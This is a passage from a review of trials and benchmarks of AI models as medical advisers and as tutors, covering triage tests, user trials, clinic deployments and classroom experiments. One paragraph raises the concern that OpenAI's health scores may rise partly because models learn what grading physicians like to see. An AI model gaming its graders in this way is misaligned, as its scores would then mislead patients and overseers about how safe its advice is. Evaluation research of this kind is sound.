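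The source of the real queries is also a weakness. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If other doctors do the same, queries collected from a general model will be the sort that doctors already expect it to handle well. A rival preprint had the opposite bias. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, it used queries from OpenEvidence and found OpenEvidence ahead. OpenEvidence also helped develop that study's data collection and paid the physicians who graded the answers. In both studies, the winner was the kind of tool that had supplied the queries. A fairer test would mix queries from both kinds of tool and add some that doctors had never typed into either.

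UpToDate also objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the result, since the researchers had published only some of the 100 queries. OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

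The study measured only the quality of answers, so it doesn't show whether patients did any better. Ghassemi thinks there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

A good average can hide a few dangerous answers. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, set out to count those. They started from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and rebuilt 100 of them so that nobody could identify the patients. The grading works as follows:

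1. Three physicians rate every plausible action for a case from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). There are 4,249 actions in all, including tests, drugs, advice and follow-up.
2. A language model matches the recommendations in an answer to the rated actions.
3. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission. Recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission.
4. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

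In the latest version, which covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Errors of commission were rarer. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with it more slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction.

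PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* (2026) gives the highest rate as 22.2%, which comes from an earlier version of the study. The revised study tests a different set of models, so the rise to 24.6% doesn't mean that models got worse.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than even the worst model's. These rates describe what could happen if a doctor did exactly what an answer recommended and nothing more, which most doctors would not do. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer had only implied it. The rates are therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting injuries. A patient with no doctor to consult might be more likely to treat an answer as complete, but would also describe the case less precisely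 than these doctors did.

The clinical tools outscored the best general models, the reverse of the *Nature Medicine* result. (Rodman is a senior author on this study.) The tasks differ, in that thoroughness counts for more in a full management plan than in an answer to a single question. Instructing the general models to be complete raised their scores, but the same instruction lowered the clinical tools' scores, probably because the clinical tools' makers had already written careful instructions into them. The clinical tools led with or without the instruction, so prompting explains only part of the difference. Selection may also explain some of it, because Wu and colleagues asked companies for automated access to their tools, and a company that expects to do badly has a reason to refuse.

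Omission is also the main weakness of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, which people see without asking a chatbot. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google in September 2026 and graded the overviews, which Google's Gemini writes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. When a rubric listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, more than a fifth of the overviews included it. Overall, they earned 38.2% of the available points, compared with 79.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the *Nature Medicine* study. The questions and graders differed, but a gap of 41 points is much larger than a change of grader would normally produce. A model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the performance of a product that the same company builds with its models.

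### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for medical questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test, by doctors at its medical school. They wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians agreed how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race, or whether someone played down the symptoms, to make 16 versions of each scenario, 960 in all. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 52% of emergencies. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the product also overstated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product,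 and that it continuously updates the model.

The 52% comes from only four of the 60 scenarios. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found in the released data that no other scenario had "emergency department now" as the single correct answer. Two of the four described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Each had 16 versions, so the 52% is 33 answers out of 64. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attacks in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). A physician who reviewed the replication wasn't convinced that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences.

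The original test also made ChatGPT Health answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same scenarios to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording and the answer format. The table shows how often the models recommended less urgent care than "emergency department now" in the four emergencies.

| | Answer includes a letter | Answer in prose only |
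|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Prose answers look much more dangerous mostly because of how they were scored. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The graders had to assign this advice to one of four categories and often chose "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of prose answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could reply. This has no simple correction, because prose answers can also look safer than lettered ones. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but chose the matching letter in six or fewer.

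The replication makes the 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself, which was unavailable in their region, so their results don't show that it is safe. The replication also doesn't affect another of the original findings. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line alert to users at high risk of suicide, but the Mount Sinai researchers found that the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when the user described a specific plan.

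### How far OpenAI now trains for health

GPT-4 had not been optimised for medicine when researchers first gave it licensing questions in 2023, but OpenAI now trains its models for medical use. In January 2026 the company launched a set of products for hospitals and described the GPT-5 models behind them as "built for healthcare" (OpenAI, 2026). It said that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses and that 230 million people a week were asking about health. Scores have risen accordingly, with OpenAI reporting 32.0 on HealthBench for GPT-4o and 67.2 for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

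GPT-5.2 powered the hospital products, so the model that beat the clinical tools in the *Nature Medicine* comparison had very probably received years of doctors' feedback. Its win is therefore weak evidence that skill in coding or mathematics carries over to medicine. The result does suggest that a general model with some medical training can compete with a product sold only to clinicians.

A statement about OpenAI's aims in 2026 may not apply to other developers. The 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.20 have no confirmed medical results. Google makes MedGemma, a separate family of models specialised for medicine, but that is weak evidence of how it trains Gemini.

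OpenAI's progress is also becoming harder to judge from its own tests, because physicians' feedback now feeds both the training and the rubrics. A score may rise partly because the models have learned what these physicians like to see. OpenAI has also asked a separate panel of physicians to compare answers, and across 3,500 reviewed responses they rated GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that doctors had written without AI. The company monitors live conversations too, and reported that the share of health responses with at least one suspected factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it gave no starting rate. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and even 0.29% would mean 2.9 million suspect answers in every billion.

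## Trials in which people use a model for medical decisions

Doctors who grade a model's answer usually work from a clear account of the case, and they don't see what anyone does with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, which tested what happens when members of the public ask the questions.

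Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and agreed on the best course of action in each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and the list includes meningitis and bleeding around the brain.

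Participants read up to two scenarios each and responded as though they had the symptoms. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

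| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. People using a model were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, though the paper's abstract says only that they did "no better". The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of action. Every group beat random guessing (20%), but most people still chose wrongly, usually by underestimating how urgent the case was.

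The 60-point gap between the models and their users in identifying conditions probably overstates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, which favours long lists, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more than the 1.33 that people averaged. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because models and people each give exactly one answer, and the gap there is about 12 points. The models' own recommendations were wrong about 44% of the time, so even someone who described a case perfectly and followed the recommendation would have chosen wrongly that often.

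### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. Roughly 26 points of the 60-point drop therefore occurred before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and 34 points afterwards.

Much of the early loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine did not.

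The models also made mistakes with the information they had. In two cases, a model focused on a side detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, instead of the main problem. In two others, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

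The later loss happened when users chose among the model's suggestions. Models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Part of this loss comes from having several suggestions to choose from. If a model names three conditions, one of them correct, and the user picks one at random, the conversation counts as a success but the user's answer will be wrong two times out of three. A model could help by identifying which condition fits best and explaining why, instead of giving an unsorted list.

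Some users made the task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One user withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. Others steered the conversation away from the model's errors, so people without medical training could sometimes notice them.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

A developer could easily run two cheaper tests before release, and Bean and colleagues checked whether either would have predicted these failures.

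The researchers also tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned the same conditions as the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming a relevant condition. In several, the model scored above 80% and its users below 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' success, so a developer couldn't have subtracted a fixed amount to allow for human error. Some of the scores are imprecise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding around the brain. This would weaken any correlation, but it wouldn't explain why the exam scores were so much higher.

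For the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It read a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the participants, ten times for each combination of scenario and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, both better than real people. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right action either every time or never.

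The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. They predicted this only weakly for the choice of action: where the simulated patients' accuracy was 10 points higher, accuracy among GPT-4o's real users was about 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give a developer little reason to replace human testers with simulated ones.

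### Has anything changed with newer models?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models many times. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers responds that studies of newer systems for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest that the same problems remain. But a model can fail at triage even when no user is involved. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, for example, had no human users, so it can't show whether models now help people more than they did in 2024.

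No published randomised trial appears to have confirmed or overturned the result with members of the public and models from 2025 or 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology sponsored and ran a larger trial with newer models from April to July 2025, but the registry entry gives no results. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes how 6,360 people read a short medical case, guessed the cause and chose a level of care. They then consulted either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again.

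One exclusion rule could bias the results, which have not yet appeared. The researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six minutes with DeepSeek. If this removed more careless participants from the DeepSeek group, DeepSeek would look more helpful than it was. Comparing each person's answers before and after using the tool would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

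Tests of models without users give mixed evidence of improvement. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a study that gave successive ChatGPT models the same cases and asked whether each was an emergency, needed a doctor or could be treated at home. Accuracy had improved only slightly since GPT-4, and the best model reached 74%. Newer models may therefore have corrected few of the errors in judging urgency that the 2024 models made when tested without users.

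In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested how recent models respond to an incomplete opening message. In July 2026 they gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four cases that begin vaguely and reveal the danger later. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. All three did better with a patient who wrote "chest hurt", giving warnings and asking questions.

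Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, and none gave premature advice in any of the 12 conversations. But only one model in three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. The models corrected nearly all the dangerous plans that patients mentioned, with or without the instruction, so an incomplete first reply doesn't necessarily lead to harm if the patient keeps talking. The study ran each model through each scripted case only once per condition, so it can show that the behaviour still occurs but not how often it harms anyone.

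Other people's comments about a patient's symptoms can also mislead a newer model. Hua and colleagues cite a finding from the ChatGPT Health test that when family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases rose nearly twelvefold, though the uncertainty is wide (3.7 to 36.6 times). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

### Models that lead the interview

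If users don't know which facts matter, the model could ask for them, as a doctor does. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Their system, AMIE, runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without any extra medical training. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, asks questions to fill the gaps, and tells the patient what it has understood so they can correct it before it suggests possible diagnoses.

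Patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe as those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners, but less practical and less cost-effective.

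This is good evidence that a general model from 2025 can get the necessary facts from real patients when it does the interviewing, but weaker evidence that the problem Bean and colleagues found can be solved. The 90% describes AMIE's list, whereas their trial measured what people had taken in by the end. The AMIE study also had no comparison group, a doctor watched every conversation, and clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care.

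People may welcome clarifying questions from a chatbot. In an experiment from *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants asked two chatbots about their own health concerns. The one designed to seek context included a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary one. Participants preferred it, even though the conversations were longer. Their preference doesn't show that its advice was more accurate, but it suggests that chatbots can ask more questions without driving users away, at least if they also give an answer immediately, as this one did.

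### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors have also failed to get the full benefit of a model, though they should be better than the public at describing a case and recognising a good suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4 as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

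The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. A modest benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

A later trial found a clearer benefit on a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do next in five cases, and researchers graded the answers against rubrics. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time, or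 longer answers, may account for some of the gain. Still, a doctor listing sensible next steps can use several of the model's suggestions without having to decide which one is right.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those using a model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model and none of the control group got the diagnosis right.

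### An automatic second opinion in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a model with real patients on a much larger scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. The clinics' tool, AI Consult, sends the notes from a visit to GPT-4o as the clinician fills them in. A green mark means there are no concerns, a yellow one means there is advice to read, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must look at it before continuing. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for help, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

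*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. At that rate, it would prevent one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

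Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial with patients' outcomes as the main measure, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed more advanced care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

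The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjusted result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction could change because the trial randomised clinicians, which left the groups unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another 90 of 675 did. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. Even so, an estimate that changes direction after adjustment should be treated with caution.

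The trial's results don't rule out a useful benefit either. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, but they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Hospital admissions and deaths were so rare that detecting a modest difference in them could require more than 100,000 patients.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the improvement may partly reflect the model's wording rather than different care. Correct antibiotic use, for example, didn't differ detectably between the groups.

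The model read the patient's record, so nobody had to describe the patient to it, but clinicians still had to act on its advice, and they often didn't fully follow good advice. The experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

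### Why kinds of user differ, and what written cases leave out

People with no medical training have to decide which symptoms to mention and then which suggestion to believe. Doctors and medical students given a written case have most of the symptoms selected for them, and they already know which details matter. The students probably gained so much because they knew enough to recognise a plausible diagnosis but were unlikely to think of a rare one themselves. The doctors had less to gain, and may have trusted their own first impressions more. How much a model helps the public also depends on what they would use instead, which for common conditions includes health websites written for patients.

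These explanations are only guesses, because the trials used different cases, models and scoring. To test them, researchers would have to give the public, students and doctors the same cases with the same model.

Trials that use written scenarios could also overstate or understate how well the public would do with a real illness. A scenario lists the patient's medical history, which a frightened person might not think to mention. But a real patient can answer a question that the text doesn't cover, such as whether the pain is getting worse. Bean and colleagues' participants earned £2.25 each and were not in pain or afraid. Someone who is actually ill might read the model's reply more carefully, or stop after the first paragraph.

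Accuracy in the trial does not measure how often people would make errors in ordinary use. Each of the ten scenarios counted about equally, so bleeding around the brain had as much weight as hay fever, which is far more common. The scenarios also ended when the participant chose a course of action. A real patient who wrongly decides to stay at home may change their mind an hour later, ask a relative, or get worse without noticing, and a written scenario can't show which of these is likely.

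Trials with real patients avoid most of these problems but have to protect the people taking part. AMIE's patients had a doctor watching and an appointment already booked, and the Kenyan trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment. So neither trial can show what happens when someone home alone in an emergency asks a chatbot what to do.

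## Trials of models as teachers

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash needs the right answer, but a student also needs to learn how to work it out alone. A model can answer all of a student's questions correctly and still leave the student unable to solve the next problem. Tutoring and teaching made up about a tenth of the ChatGPT messages that OpenAI sampled in 2025.

### Why a full solution can be the wrong reply

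One problem from a Turkish maths class is to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A model finds that the given line's slope is 2/3, writes y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2) and simplifies this to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A teacher has to be able to do the same and also find out where the student went wrong. A student who says the slope is 2 has probably taken the number in front of x without rearranging the equation first. Seeing the full solution might not clear up that mistake, and the student might not notice because the homework is now right.

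Training on automatically checked answers gives a model little practice at teaching. A program that checks for 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 doesn't reward a good hint. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* nevertheless predicts that models will make effective tutors in whatever subjects they score highly on. Its experiment, with 274 learners, found gains of 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with none. A tutor that can't find the slope of a line certainly can't diagnose a student's error in finding it. But *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, although GPT-4 does much better on reasoning tests. The analysis may have had too few studies to detect a difference.

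### Practice scores and exam scores in Turkey

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can harm learning comes from a field experiment in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025, studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period:

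- The control group had course notes and a textbook.
- The "GPT Base" group had GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT's, with an instruction to help the student solve the problem.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same window, but the instructions also contained the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. They told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores on a 0-to-1 scale and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Each of the other scores in this table is a control group average plus a chatbot's estimated effect.

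| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice (AI allowed in the GPT groups) | 0.284 | 0.421 (+48%) | 0.645 (+127%) |
| Exam (no AI) | 0.321 | 0.267 (−17%) | 0.317 (−1%) |

In the exam, the textbook and GPT Tutor groups scored about the same, and the GPT Base group scored lowest. A developer who tested only practice would conclude that GPT Tutor was excellent, GPT Base was good and the textbook was worst. The practice scores also don't show how much students learned from GPT Tutor. It improved practice scores by 127%, but its effect on the exam has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.02, so it improved exam scores by at most about 7%, and quite possibly not at all.

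GPT Tutor's students had the largest drop in score between practice and exam (0.328), although the tool did them no detectable harm. A student who scores lower without the tool hasn't necessarily learned less, so checking for harm required a control group that sat the same exam.

Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4's maths errors caused the harm. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when they asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, and a newer model would do far better. They compared problems on which GPT-4 made many errors with problems on which it made few. Its faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. For a problem that GPT-4 always got right, their estimates imply a practice gain of 0.362 and an exam effect of −0.035, with an interval that includes zero. If that extrapolation holds, a more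 accurate chatbot would raise practice scores much more but still not help in the exam.

The more likely cause is copying. Students using GPT Base mostly asked it for the answer, and its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, though the arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch. These students did not think they had learned less than others, and students using GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Thumbs-up ratings in a live test would therefore probably have missed the harm.

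The experiment can't show which of GPT Tutor's safeguards mattered, because the tutor had both the correct solutions and the instruction to withhold them. It also covers only one subject in one school, at a time when chatbots were new. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that they had tested one tool with fairly simple prompts. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), a smaller study of 148 university students learning to write proofs, also found that access to a specialised AI tutor improved homework without significantly improving exam results, but it found no significant harm to those results.

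### Trials with a teacher in charge

Several trials with better results had a person between the model and the student, or at least in the room. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that students never see. Human tutors teaching maths by chat could press a button to get three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. In spring 2024, the researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who together taught 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12 in a southern US school district.

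Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors the gain was up to 9 points, which makes sense if the tool mostly supplies what a good tutor would have said. The researchers had planned to use a standardised test at the end of the year, but pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so they used the lesson tests instead. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise the standardised score by 0.024 standard deviations (SD), a tiny gain. At about $20 per tutor per year, the tool might still be worth buying.

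The World Bank's programme in Edo State, Nigeria, used an ordinary chatbot. According to Vota (2025), teachers led 800 first-year senior secondary students through exercises with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in after-school English classes in mid-2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a gain of 0.31 SD after six weeks on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Students would naturally pick up the last two by using Copilot. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD. This is still large for a school programme, but it is the effect of the whole programme, including the teachers and the extra lessons, not of Copilot alone.

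*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a model that Google trained specifically to teach. In the trial, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools worked through maths questions on Eedi, an online learning platform. A pupil who got a question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a human tutor. In some chats the tutor worked alone, and in others LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

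| Share answering correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over hints fell from 28 points on the question pupils had just discussed to 10 points on the next topic. The human tutors' advantage fell from 26 points to 4.5. Even with good tutoring, pupils' success on the problem at hand greatly overstates how much they can apply to the next one.

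Google and Eedi emphasise LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next topic. The interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM was probably at least as good, but the trial doesn't establish that it was better. It also doesn't show what LearnLM would do unsupervised, because tutors checked its drafts. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts but changed about a quarter of the messages. The most common reason was pacing, which accounted for 44% of the changes. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had understood or lost patience, which suggests that a tutor can also fail by never giving the answer.

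A teacher's involvement doesn't guarantee a good result either. FutureEd describes a draft study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, the psychologist Angela Duckworth and others, which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkey. Sungu thinks the teachers used AI to generate homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and the results weren't good enough. The model had much less to do in Tutor CoPilot, because the tutor was already talking to the pupil and only needed the next sentence.

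### The largest trials of 2026

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most ambitious trial so far, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. The researchers included Hamsa Bastani and Sungu, from the Turkish experiment. They helped instructors design their own tools rather than supplying a single one. These included coaches that asked questions, practice for exams, and role-plays in which students interviewed simulated managers or customers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term, then compared how each class's results on exams taken without AI had changed from previous years.

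Students in the classes with AI improved by 0.32 SD more than those in the waiting classes (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The median effect in randomised trials in schools is about 0.10 SD. The interval is wide because the researchers randomised classes rather than students, and only 44 class-terms counted towards the learning result. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the trial probably measures what the instructors' designs added to that. This is more useful to a university than a comparison with no AI.

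The trial can't show which designs worked. Instructors who set both the AI practice questions and the exam may have prepared students unusually well for that exam. Nearly all the classes were in applied, quantitative subjects such as statistics, so the result may not hold for history or languages.

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested general models with very little added instruction. Their employer, Handshake AI, funded the work. In summer 2026, 2,383 adults took a practice test for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27.

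The AI tutors scored 0.6 points below the human tutors overall, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 below to 1.0 above. The researchers had defined "equivalent" as a difference of no more than 4.1 points, so the result met their definition. That margin is fairly generous, at two-thirds of the 6.2-point benefit of AI tutoring, though the interval would also fit within a much stricter one. The verbal section alone did not meet the definition. StudentBench had no group that only did practice questions for an hour, so some of the 6.2 points may come from practice that needed no tutor.

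Ordinary chatbots may sometimes help students learn, despite the Turkish result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, including a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, this half scored 0.28 SD higher than the others. Cheating may explain some of the gain, since students with AI admitted to more rule-breaking on that test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD.

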